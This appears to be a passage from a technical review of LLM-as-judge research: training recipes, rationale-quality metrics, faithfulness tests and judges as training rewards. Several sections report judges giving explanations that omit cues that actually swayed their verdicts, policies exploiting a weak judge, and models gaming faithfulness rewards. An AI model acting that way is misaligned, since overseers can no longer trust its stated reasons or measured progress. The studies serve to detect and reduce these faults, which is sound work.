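Xu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning takes too much compute and breaks too easily to use on millions of examples, so they fine-tuned FARE on 2.5 million examples without it. The examples cover five tasks: comparing two answers, finding the first wrong step, rating a single answer, checking an answer against a reference, and checking an answer without one.

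The judge trains on the data in large batches. For each item, the current judge writes four outputs, and the builders keep one at random from those with the right verdict, or drop the item if there are none. The judge trains on the kept outputs and starts the next batch with its updated parameters, unlike Self-Taught Evaluators, which starts over every time. Within a batch, items with four right verdicts come first and those with only one come last. This order raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's score for finding wrong steps from 53.4 to 58.0 but barely changed pairwise accuracy.

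FARE may not take less compute to train than J1. It generates four outputs for each of 2.5 million items, or 10 million in total, while one pass over J1's 22,000 pairs, with five rationales for each pair in each order, generates 220,000. But each update in FARE is simple, and new outputs are generated in large batches, about 50 batches for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 10 for the 20-billion-parameter one. Before its main training, the 8-billion-parameter judge also learned to imitate examples from a teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B.

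The next table gives average accuracy on five pairwise benchmarks and F1 score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge finds the first wrong step.

| Judge | Pairwise | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before the main training | 57.4 | 38.3 |
| FARE-8B | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| FARE-8B, verdict only | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B, before training | 66.6 | 73.9 |
| FARE-20B | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| FARE-20B, verdict only | 72.1 | 73.3 |

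About half of the pairwise improvement comes from When2Call, a test of choosing the right tool, on which FARE-8B's score rose from 59.7% to 80.3%. The training data include preference pairs from When2Call's creators, so FARE-8B had already trained on the same kind of item. On the other four benchmarks, FARE-8B gained 5.6 points on average and FARE-20B gained 3.7.

FARE-8B judges pairs of responses better when it writes no critique, scoring higher on all five pairwise benchmarks. Its developers had removed the critique from 40% of its training examples so that it would learn to give a verdict directly. A filter that checks only verdicts doesn't test whether the critiques helped to produce them, and in this case the critiques seem to have made the verdicts worse. FARE-20B, however, loses 11 points without its reasoning on ProcessBench, where it has to work through a solution to find the error.

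Xu and colleagues report that position bias also shrank as training went on, although the method doesn't reward consistency. FARE-8B gave the same verdict in both response orders on 82.3% of pairs, up from 72.6% before the main training.

FARE-8B beats the small J1 by 13.7 points on JudgeBench (55.7% to 42.0%), but its starting model was already ahead, 48.3% to 32.3%. J1 gained 9.7 points from its training and FARE-8B gained 7.4, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning on millions of examples is better than reinforcement learning on thousands.

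### The strongest open recipes

Among the judges here, J1 on Qwen3-32B scores highest on correctness tasks, with 76.8% on PPE correctness and 71.4% on JudgeBench. FARE-20B scored 74.4% and 64.3%, and the two are level on RM-Bench at about 90%. Much of both judges' performance comes from their starting models. J1 beats plain Qwen3-32B on JudgeBench by only 0.6 points, or two pairs out of 350. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, with only a prompt and its reasoning effort set to low, scored 77.8% on PPE correctness, 70.3% on JudgeBench and 92.0% on RM-Bench. A builder who can run a model of that size may not need to train a judge. The main benefit of these recipes is a smaller judge that performs nearly as well.

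Those results all date from 2025, and the judges from autumn 2026 are hard to rank against them. *RightDiff* (2026), from November, uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B as its prompted judges. All three were released in 2024, so a lead over them is weak evidence of how it ranks among current judges. The developers of the Indian-language judge ran only part of JudgeBench and capped output length.

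The new methods keep the basic procedure but train the judge on more than whether its verdict was right. The Indian-language judge learns from graded ratings. Su and colleagues have a specialist judge rate every token, so parts of the same rationale can receive different credit. *Judging the Justification* also scores the reasons behind a verdict.

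## Checking whether the reasons support the verdict

A judge that picks the right answer may still give bad reasons for it, such as praising the answer's bullet points when it was better because it was more accurate. A judge may also give good reasons that didn't affect its decision, for instance if it chose an answer for its length and then produced sound arguments for it. A test for one of these faults doesn't detect the other. Researchers check whether the reasons are good by comparing them with reasons that people gave or by checking them against the answers. To find out whether the reasons produced the verdict, they have to change the rationale, or a hint in the prompt, and see whether the verdict changes too.

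### Counting the human reasons that a judge recovers

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, measures the quality of reasons with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts picked the better of two answers and explained why. The researchers used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points and remove vague remarks and repeats. They sampled 250 items from each of four areas (general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks) and kept those with three to seven points.

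The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares the two lists and gives each possible match between human reason $i$ and judge's reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1. A match needs the same specific evidence, so "B is more accurate" earns nothing if the human named a particular error. Each reason can count only once, which keeps one broad remark from matching several human points. If $H$ is the list of human reasons and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing, the rationale consistency for one item is

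$$RC = \frac{1}{|H|}\, \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij},$$

and a judge's overall score is the average over all items.

In one item, a user asks for ads for a game called Tips, with the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. Response A has four slogans with hashtags, and Response B has three labeled options. The human expert preferred B and made four points. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose B.

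| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, and B does | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters, and B doesn't | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| Rationale consistency | 0/4 = 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

o3-mini praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which promises ads under 100 characters. It didn't check whether the ads kept to that length. A lenient grader might have given it partial credit for mentioning the limit at all.

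Across the benchmark, o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two had similar accuracy. Even the best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4. These scores are more useful for comparing judges than for estimating how many of a judge's reasons were wrong. Each judge could list only five reasons, so it could recover at most 71% of a list of seven, and a good reason that no expert wrote down received no credit.

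The comparisons seem fairly stable. Replacing the grading model with DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the scores ($R^2 = 0.983$). The ranking of judges was also similar on 207 creative-writing items that other people had annotated, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Agreement between two graders shows that they match reasons in the same way, but not that the human lists are complete.

Wang and colleagues call o3-mini's pattern "deceptive alignment", meaning that a judge is right for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The study doesn't test for such a strategy, and a judge could prefer emoji without having one.

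### What verdict-only training does to the reasons

The researchers then trained a judge on HelpSteer3 with a verdict-only reward. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211, and from 0.239 to 0.168 on the creative-writing items. The researchers also used DeepSeek-R1 to check the judge's individual reasons for common flaws. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge stopped checking carefully because relying on superficial cues earned nearly the same reward with less work.

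Their remedy is to multiply the verdict reward, which is 1 or 0, by a reward for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{k} P_k\, m_k.$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of matches among the first $k$ reasons. In the Tips example, a judge with the right verdict scores $(1+1+1)/4 = 0.75$ if it lists three matching reasons first, but only $(1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 \approx 0.36$ if it puts two empty remarks before them. Empty remarks at the end don't lower the score, though, and training sets no limit on the number of reasons. A judge could therefore gain by adding reasons, since one of them might match.

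With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.372 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing, consistency reached 0.253, well above the verdict-only judge's score but only 0.014 above the untrained judge's. The larger gain on HelpSteer3 may come partly from the judge learning what that dataset's experts tend to mention.

Accuracy also improved on two benchmarks that the judges had not trained on. The table gives it in percent.

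| Starting model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The JudgeBench gains are the study's best evidence that better reasons lead to better verdicts. JudgeBench tests correctness, so a judge can't raise its score just by sharing the experts' taste. The gains are 32 and 22 pairs out of 350, and about half of them are on knowledge questions.

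The researchers also used the two 30-billion-parameter judges to train policies, which they tested on Arena-Hard v2, a set of demanding user prompts. Before training, the policy scored 12.6% on hard prompts and 41.1% on creative writing. Training with the verdict-only judge raised these scores to 19.1% and 62.0%, and training with the combined-reward judge raised them to 21.2% and 69.1%. The published margins of error for the two judges overlap on hard prompts but not on creative writing. Wang and colleagues note that creative prompts often contain constraints, such as word limits or required elements, that a careless judge can miss.

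The researchers also tried rewarding the judge for its reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons, because the reward did not depend on whether the two agreed.

### Spurious correctness and fidelity

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company StepFun, grades the rationale as a whole instead of counting points. A grading model identifies the decisive factors in a reference rationale and checks whether the judge named them. In the paper's example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a short list of advice, while the other lectures about the amygdala. The judge picks the sympathetic answer, but only because its bulleted list is easy to scan.

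The share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails this check is called spurious correctness, $S$. Fidelity, $F$, is the share of all items on which both the verdict and the rationale are right. If the judge's accuracy is $a$, then

$$F = a\,(1 - S).$$

Two judges with nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 can differ widely on this measure. RRM-32B is the 32-billion-parameter version of the Reward Reasoning Model.

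| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 0.747 × 0.410 = 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5% |

Lai and colleagues used each of these judges to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The judge compared every new answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the policy earned +1 if the judge preferred the new answer and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's scores on independent tests kept improving, but with RRM-32B they collapsed.

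This result is surprising because the two judges score about the same on ordinary benchmarks. Fidelity is a plausible cause, because a policy can easily learn to produce surface features that a judge wrongly rewards. But the judges also differ in their starting models and training. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which might help in some other way.

#### Training with the rationale check

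The next experiment is better controlled because the researchers trained the judges with the same data and settings and changed only the reward. One judge was rewarded based only on its verdict, while the R-Align judge was rewarded only if its verdict was right and a grading model, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted its rationale. The researchers then used each judge to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. The first three columns of numbers are for HelpSteer3, and the last is the Qwen3-8B policy's average on eight tests, which was 53.9 before this training.

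| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Verdict-only, 8B | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| R-Align, 8B | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt only | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Verdict-only, 14B | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| R-Align, 14B | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

At 14 billion parameters, training on verdicts alone made the judge more accurate but its rationales worse, as in the Qwen team's study. At 8 billion, it had little effect on HelpSteer3. Rewarding the rationale raised fidelity at both sizes, and policies trained with the resulting judges scored an average of just over two points higher than those trained with a verdict-only judge.

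Most of the policies' gains came on open-ended chat. The study's abstract reports consistent gains across science and mathematics, coding, instruction following and general tasks, but the policy trained with the 14B R-Align judge scored slightly lower than the starting policy on all five tests outside general chat. Its LiveCodeBench score, for example, fell from 50.8 to 49.4. The claim is more accurate as a comparison with verdict-only judges, though there are exceptions. On IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, the policy scored 26.9 when trained with the 8B R-Align judge and 30.3 with the verdict-only one.

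#### How well fidelity predicts the policy's quality

Lai and colleagues report that fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlates at 0.947 with the policy's average, while accuracy correlates at only 0.366. These figures are apparently based on seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B.

Without RRM-32B, the correlations calculated from the table are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, so most of the published contrast depends on a single judge. An average score of about 54.8 for the policy from RRM-32B would be consistent with both published correlations. That is still above the starting policy's 53.9, so the score may not come from the lowest point of the collapse.

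Fidelity keeps a clearer lead on PPE's human preferences, by 0.92 to 0.65 among the same six judges. But six judges from only two starting models are too few to establish such a difference. In the table, verdict-only training raised fidelity slightly but lowered the policy's average at 8B, and did the opposite at 14B. Fidelity may be good at identifying very bad judges but too imprecise to rank similar ones.

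#### One model wrote the references and graded the matches

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference rationales and decided whether each judge's rationale matched them. It also had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, Gemini was given the label and told to justify it, citing tone or formatting if it found no larger difference. It agreed with only 62.7% of PPE's human votes, fewer than most judges in the comparison, so its low spurious correctness on PPE may reflect little more than agreement with itself.

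The HelpSteer3 references are more trustworthy because Gemini had to build them from comments by human annotators. Gemini also showed little sign of favoring its own family, since GPT-5 with thinking had lower spurious correctness than Gemini-2.5-Pro on all three benchmarks.

To check the grading, Lai and colleagues had people review 53 correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B. Gemini's decisions matched the human ones with an F1 score of 0.90, which suggests that Gemini can compare two rationales reliably. This check doesn't test whether the references contain the right reasons, or how Gemini grades its own rationales.

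A valid reason can also fail the check because it differs from the one in the reference. Lai and colleagues concede this but argue that it matters little in practice, since strong models rarely fail. The best evidence for this is GPT-5 with thinking, which comes from another developer and still failed on only 11.7% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. If experts often disagreed about the decisive reason, it should have failed more often. However, a long rationale that covers many points may be more likely to include the expected reason, and the check would then underrate a judge that gives only one good reason.

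Thinking lowered spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5, from 15.7% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for Qwen3-4B. Lai and colleagues cite these models as evidence that reasoning helps. They don't discuss DeepSeek-V3.2, for which thinking raised the rate on all three benchmarks, including from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3, even though its verdicts became slightly more accurate. The model may work out the decisive point while thinking and then leave it out of a shorter final explanation, but Lai and colleagues don't test this.

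### Rewards that need fewer human reasons

Few preference datasets contain explanations. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs in the training mixture of *EnGRICH* have human critiques. The Qwen team's method, which rewards the reasons, can use only those pairs, whereas verdict-only training can use all of them. *EnGRICH* compared the two methods, starting from Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. With Qwen3-4B, both averaged 65.9% on seven benchmarks. With Gemma, rewarding the reasons gave 66.6% and verdict-only training gave 67.4%. The policies trained with the two Gemma judges were also about equally good.

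This rerun doesn't reproduce the large gains that the Qwen team reported, but the method did about as well as verdict-only training while using a fifth as many pairs. The study doesn't include a verdict-only judge trained on the same 12,000 pairs, which would show whether the method does better with the same amount of data.

*EnGRICH* instead uses the human critiques to train a second model, which writes one to five key points for any pair. A verifier then checks the judge's critique against them. If the critique matches $m$ points, omits $u$ and misstates $e$, its score is

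$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

With three matches, one omission and one misstatement, $q = 6/9 \approx 0.67$. If the judge had left out the misstated point, $q$ would be $6/8 = 0.75$, so misstating a key point lowers $q$ more than omitting it. False claims about anything else do not lower $q$.

A right verdict gets a reward of $1 + \lambda q$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reasons, and a wrong one gets 0. In the Qwen team's formula, by contrast, a right verdict with no matching reasons also gets 0, so a sound judgment can go unrewarded if the experts mentioned none of its reasons. When all the rationales in a group reach the wrong verdict, GRPO gets no training signal, so the new method shows the judge which key points it missed or misstated, without revealing the label, and lets it try again.

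Judges trained this way averaged 69.2% with Qwen3-4B and 70.3% with Gemma. When the researchers trained the Gemma judge without the reward for reasons, the share of its correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.5 assessed the critiques' reliability by comparing them with human critiques.

#### Checking the argument without a reference

*Judging the Justification* objects to reference matching altogether. A valid rationale can differ from the reference, and one that resembles it can still rest on a false claim. Its method, DeCert, scores three properties instead and takes their geometric mean, so that a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another:

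- Soundness measures whether the evidence supports each claim and each conclusion follows from its premises. A conclusion is only as sound as the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage measures whether the rationale deals with the important differences between the answers. A language model lists up to six of these without seeing the judge's rationale or verdict.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, even if everything the judge left unsaid favors the other answer.

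For general requests, the researchers give correctness and instruction following a weight of 0.30 each, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale shows that A wins on correctness and instruction following but doesn't cover the other two criteria. In the worst case, B wins on both completeness and clarity, and A's margin is still $0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20$, so the reasons are enough to support choosing A. If the rationale had shown only that A wins on completeness and clarity, the worst-case margin would be $0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20$, and the reasons would not be enough.

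DeCert then trains the judge with DPO. Some of the training pairs are two rationales with the same correct verdict but different scores, so only the quality of the argument separates them. With Qwen3-8B, the full method reached 76.2% accuracy on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% for training on verdicts alone. It also raised agreement with the human reasons in HelpSteer3, measured by the Qwen team's ranking formula, from 0.206 for the untrained judge to 0.262. The judge never saw those reasons in training, so this is fairly good evidence that the two approaches measure something in common.

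The researchers also made a small edit to one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs, changing an important point, and checked whether the rationale changed with it. After training, the Llama judge updated the assessment in its rationale in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated an outdated claim in 11.1%, down from 34.0%.

Verdicts don't always reflect whether an answer meets a criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* had a model write one answer that met a given criterion and another that violated it, then asked Qwen2.5-7B to judge each separately. Across 493 pairs, the verdict changed in the right direction in only 37.7%, stayed the same in 44.4%, and changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%.

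Both experiments edit the answers, so they show whether a judge detects the edits. They can't show whether the judge needed its written reasons to reach the verdict, a limit that *Judging the Justification* acknowledges.

### Testing whether the reasons produced the verdict

A judge that writes its rationale before its verdict can use the rationale to decide, but reading the answers may already have determined the verdict. In the earlier formula, the rationale $c$ matters only if changing it changes $P(v \mid c, x)$, the probability of verdict $v$ given the rationale and the prompt. If the judge picks answer A whatever $c$ contains, even an excellent rationale has no effect on the verdict.

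#### Hidden cues that the rationale doesn't mention

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false labels to pairs of answers, such as a note that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. They swapped the labels, measured how much the judge's choices moved toward the favored label, and counted how often the judge mentioned the label in its explanation. Six judges each compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. The table shows some of the more revealing results.

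| Judge | Task | Labels | Shift in choices | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | New or old | 71 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Factual | New or old | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual | New or old | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual | Black or white author | −3 points | 46% |

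Anyone who read only Claude's explanations would have missed a label that moved its choices by 71 points. In contrast, the last row shows that Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping it had almost no effect on the verdicts. Whether an explanation mentions a factor is therefore poor evidence of whether that factor influenced the judge.

Labels had more effect on stories than on factual answers, with an average shift of about 23 points compared with 18, and judges mentioned the labels less often for stories (2% compared with 10%). Judges may have fewer firm reasons to outweigh the label when they evaluate a story.

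However, the prompt told the judges to name the better answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict. The study shows that explanations written after a verdict can omit the real reasons for it, but a judge that reasons first might do better. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already used the same two measures and found that verdicts shifted with no acknowledgment. Reasoning first doesn't remove the effect completely, since naming an answer's author still swayed Jayarao and colleagues' thinking judge on some pairs.

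#### Locking the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a way to make the reasons come first. Most of their experiments use two paraphrases of the same summary by the same language model, so the sensible verdict is a tie. The researchers then labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older extraction program, swapped the labels, or added an uninformative badge. They compared three procedures on five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

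- In the plain procedure, the judge chooses a summary and explains why.
- In the criteria procedure, the prompt also names accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- In the evidence-lock procedure, the judge first writes notes with quotations on each criterion. It can't edit the notes afterwards, and it must base its scores and verdict on them.

In one test, the judges first saw swapped labels and then learned the original ones. Plain judges changed their verdict in 76 to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. Judges with locked evidence did so in 5 to 22%.

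The judges also favored padded or more confident versions of a summary. Padding changed 4 to 11% of plain verdicts and 9 to 14% of verdicts with criteria, but at most 2% of verdicts with locked evidence. The result for criteria is consistent with double counting, since a judge can reward padding under "completeness" and again under "fluency".

Part of the evidence lock's advantage comes from ties. Without labels, it called 82 to 94% of the pairs equal, while plain judges called almost none equal, so it had few preferences for a label to overturn. Ties are correct for paraphrases, but the result doesn't show how the lock would work when one summary is better. The published prompts for the other two procedures also ask for the verdict before the explanation, so the comparison partly tests the order in which the judge writes them.

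Tapwal and colleagues also report that labels led judges to rewrite their explanations heavily even when the verdict stayed the same. The average difference between the old and new text was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, this corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.50 to −0.62 between the numerical representations of the two texts. Identical texts score 1, and a value that far below zero is implausible for two explanations of the same pair. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they present these measures as relative diagnostics rather than proof that an explanation is faithful.

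#### Editing the rationale itself

A more direct test is to give the judge a different rationale. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, did this with LLaDA-8B on the task of deciding whether given evidence supported or refuted a claim. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which can fill in the words of a text in any order, so Devasier could fix either the verdict or the reasons and have the model generate the other.

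When Devasier gave the model a wrong verdict and had it write a justification, the model defended the verdict in 56% of cases, through bad logic, invented facts or other errors. In the other 44%, its justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. When Devasier gave the model all of these justifications and had it supply the verdicts, its accuracy was 57.3%. With justifications written by human fact-checkers, it was 97.1%. Devasier hid words such as "true" and "false" so that the justifications didn't state the answer.

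In this model, the verdict and the written reasons could each influence the other. When free to choose its own order, the model settled the verdict within the first few steps, even if the prompt asked for the justification first. Forcing it to write 90% of the justification before giving a verdict lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the justification overrode verdicts that had been right at the start.

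These results may not carry over to ordinary judges, which write from left to right. The justifications were also only about 48 tokens long. The equivalent experiment on a judge such as J1 or RM-R1 would involve reversing the decisive reason in a finished rationale and checking whether the verdict reversed too. In the closest test of a trained judge, Yuan and colleagues replaced LatentGRM's compressed reasoning and found that its verdicts shifted.

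*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) adds some evidence from agents that act as judges. The researchers inserted notes about the work under review. A note that asserted a finding shifted the verdict, especially if it sounded certain and came from an apparent expert. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a neutral text of equal length. Notes had about half as much influence in an assistant message in the middle of the run as in the system prompt or a final user message. On four of five datasets, judges were easier to persuade to reject good work than to accept bad work.

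Another approach is to study the judge's internal activations instead of its text. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) edited these activations in 41 judges and looked for the first layer at which an edit could flip the verdict. The median was 58% of the way through the network, earlier than the layer at which the researchers could first read the verdict. This locates the decision within the network's layers but doesn't show whether the judge made it before writing its reasons.

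In experiments on number puzzles, *CRoS* (2026) found problems with using such tests as training rewards, which would mean rewarding a judge when changes to its reasoning change its verdict. Deleting part of the reasoning also removes information, so the answer may change only because the model has to guess. Models trained on this reward learned to put less useful information in their reasoning, which made their answers easier to change. When the reward was based on inserting mistakes instead, models lost reward for noticing and correcting them, and they explored and corrected themselves less.

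## Using the judge to pick answers and train models

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to pick the best of several answers or as rewards for training a model. Picking an answer only requires identifying the best one, but training with GRPO requires a reward for every answer in the group.

### From verdicts to rewards

Suppose a model writes four travel posts about Hawaii, and a judge scores each from 0 to 9. Each post's reward can be its expected score, which keeps differences that the most likely score hides. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge gives to score $x$, the expected score is

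$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x).$$

A judge that compares pairs can give each answer a win rate instead. In a group of $N$ answers, the reward for answer $y_i$ is the share of the other answers that it beats:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,].$$

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, uses both rewards. Here is how each reward would work for the four posts, with the GRPO advantage it produces.

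| Post | Expected score | Advantage from score | Wins | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | +0.85 | 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 7.1 | +0.62 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 6.6 | +0.22 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 4.2 | −1.69 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Best-of-four selection picks A with either reward, but the two rewards have opposite effects on C in training. Training on scores makes C more probable because D's expected score is low enough to pull the group's average below C's. Training on win rates makes C less probable because C loses two of its three comparisons, and a win rate doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another.

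Win rates also don't show whether the policy is improving. Every comparison has one winner, so the average win rate in a group is always 1/2 (the paper gives it as zero), however good or bad the posts are. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

#### Why comparing every pair gets expensive

Comparing every pair of $N$ answers once takes $N(N-1)/2$ calls to the judge, which is 6 calls for four answers and 28 for eight. Doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the calls, and running each pair in both orders doubles them. With groups of eight, Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with single scores.

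NVIDIA has tried three ways of pairing answers for the judge in its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) arranges 16 answers in a circle, and the judge compares each with the next. This takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, and every answer appears once in each position, which offsets some of the position bias. An answer's reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) returned to comparing every pair to get better rewards. For the model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, NVIDIA compared every answer with one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B. This requires only one comparison per answer, but the comparisons may become less informative once the policy's answers are judged better nearly every time.

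### Whether a judge picks better answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, built a benchmark called JETTS to test judges on selection. Ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters chose among ten answers to each problem in mathematics, programming and instruction following. One of the ten was the greedy answer, which is often better than a random sample. A judge is useful only if it does better than simply submitting that answer. The researchers measured its helpfulness as

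$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}},$$

where $p_{\text{oracle}}$ is the result of always picking the best of the ten. If the greedy answer is right 60% of the time and at least one of the ten is right 80% of the time, a judge that reaches 64% has a helpfulness of 0.2.

| Selector | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | 0.177 |
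| SFR-Judge, 70B | 0.171 |
| Best scalar model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge, 8B | 0.035 |
| Prometheus-2, 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

Even the best judge achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. The two Skywork judges differ by only about 4 points on RewardBench, but the larger one was more than four times as helpful here. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges can tell less about an answer's quality from its style in JETTS, where one model writes all ten answers.

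The judges helped most with instruction following and somewhat with mathematics, but they usually made code results worse. In mathematics, none of them reliably beat a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer and needs no judge. Scoring answers one at a time helped less than comparing pairs, because the judges gave high scores so often that many answers tied for first place.

The judges' written critiques didn't help either. When a model revised its answer up to nine times in response to them, the final answer never beat both the greedy answer and one selected from ten fresh answers. The critiques often dealt with style and missed real mistakes. These judges date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about newer reasoning judges such as Mix-GRM, which outperformed rival judges at picking from ten answers.

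### When to generate more answers instead of checking them

JETTS doesn't charge the judge for its computation. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared judging with majority voting at equal cost. If one check takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as one solution, generating $S$ solutions and checking each $V$ times costs

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V),$$

measured in solutions. Their fine-tuned judges had $\lambda = 2$. With 32 checks per solution, four solutions cost 260 units, which would pay for 260 unchecked solutions and a majority vote.

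The same model solved the problems and judged the solutions. Judging needed more compute than majority voting, and the table shows how much more it needed to match majority voting and to reach the reported gain over it.

| Model | Test | To match the vote | To beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned as judge | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned as judge | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
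| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt only | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompt only | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is about five problems. Checking solutions helps when there is a lot of compute because majority voting stops improving after about 128 solutions. It also helps more on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. On the difficult AIME 2024 problems, the fine-tuned Llama judge nearly doubled the success rate of majority voting, but it used 256 times the compute.

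Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a compute budget $C$ between generating solutions and checking them as the budget grows. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to $C^{0.57}$, and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

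All of this applies only to tasks whose answers can match exactly. Four travel posts have no majority answer, so a builder who wants the best one needs a judge or reward model.

#### What later work has changed

Later studies mostly agree that generating more solutions is better at small compute budgets, but they also show that a scalar model that takes little compute to run can improve the vote. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters and added up its scores for all solutions with the same final answer. On AIME 2025, with 32 solutions per problem, this weighted vote was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a plain majority vote and 60.8% for the highest-scoring solution. The exam has only 30 problems, but the weighted vote also beat the plain majority on three other tests,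 by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

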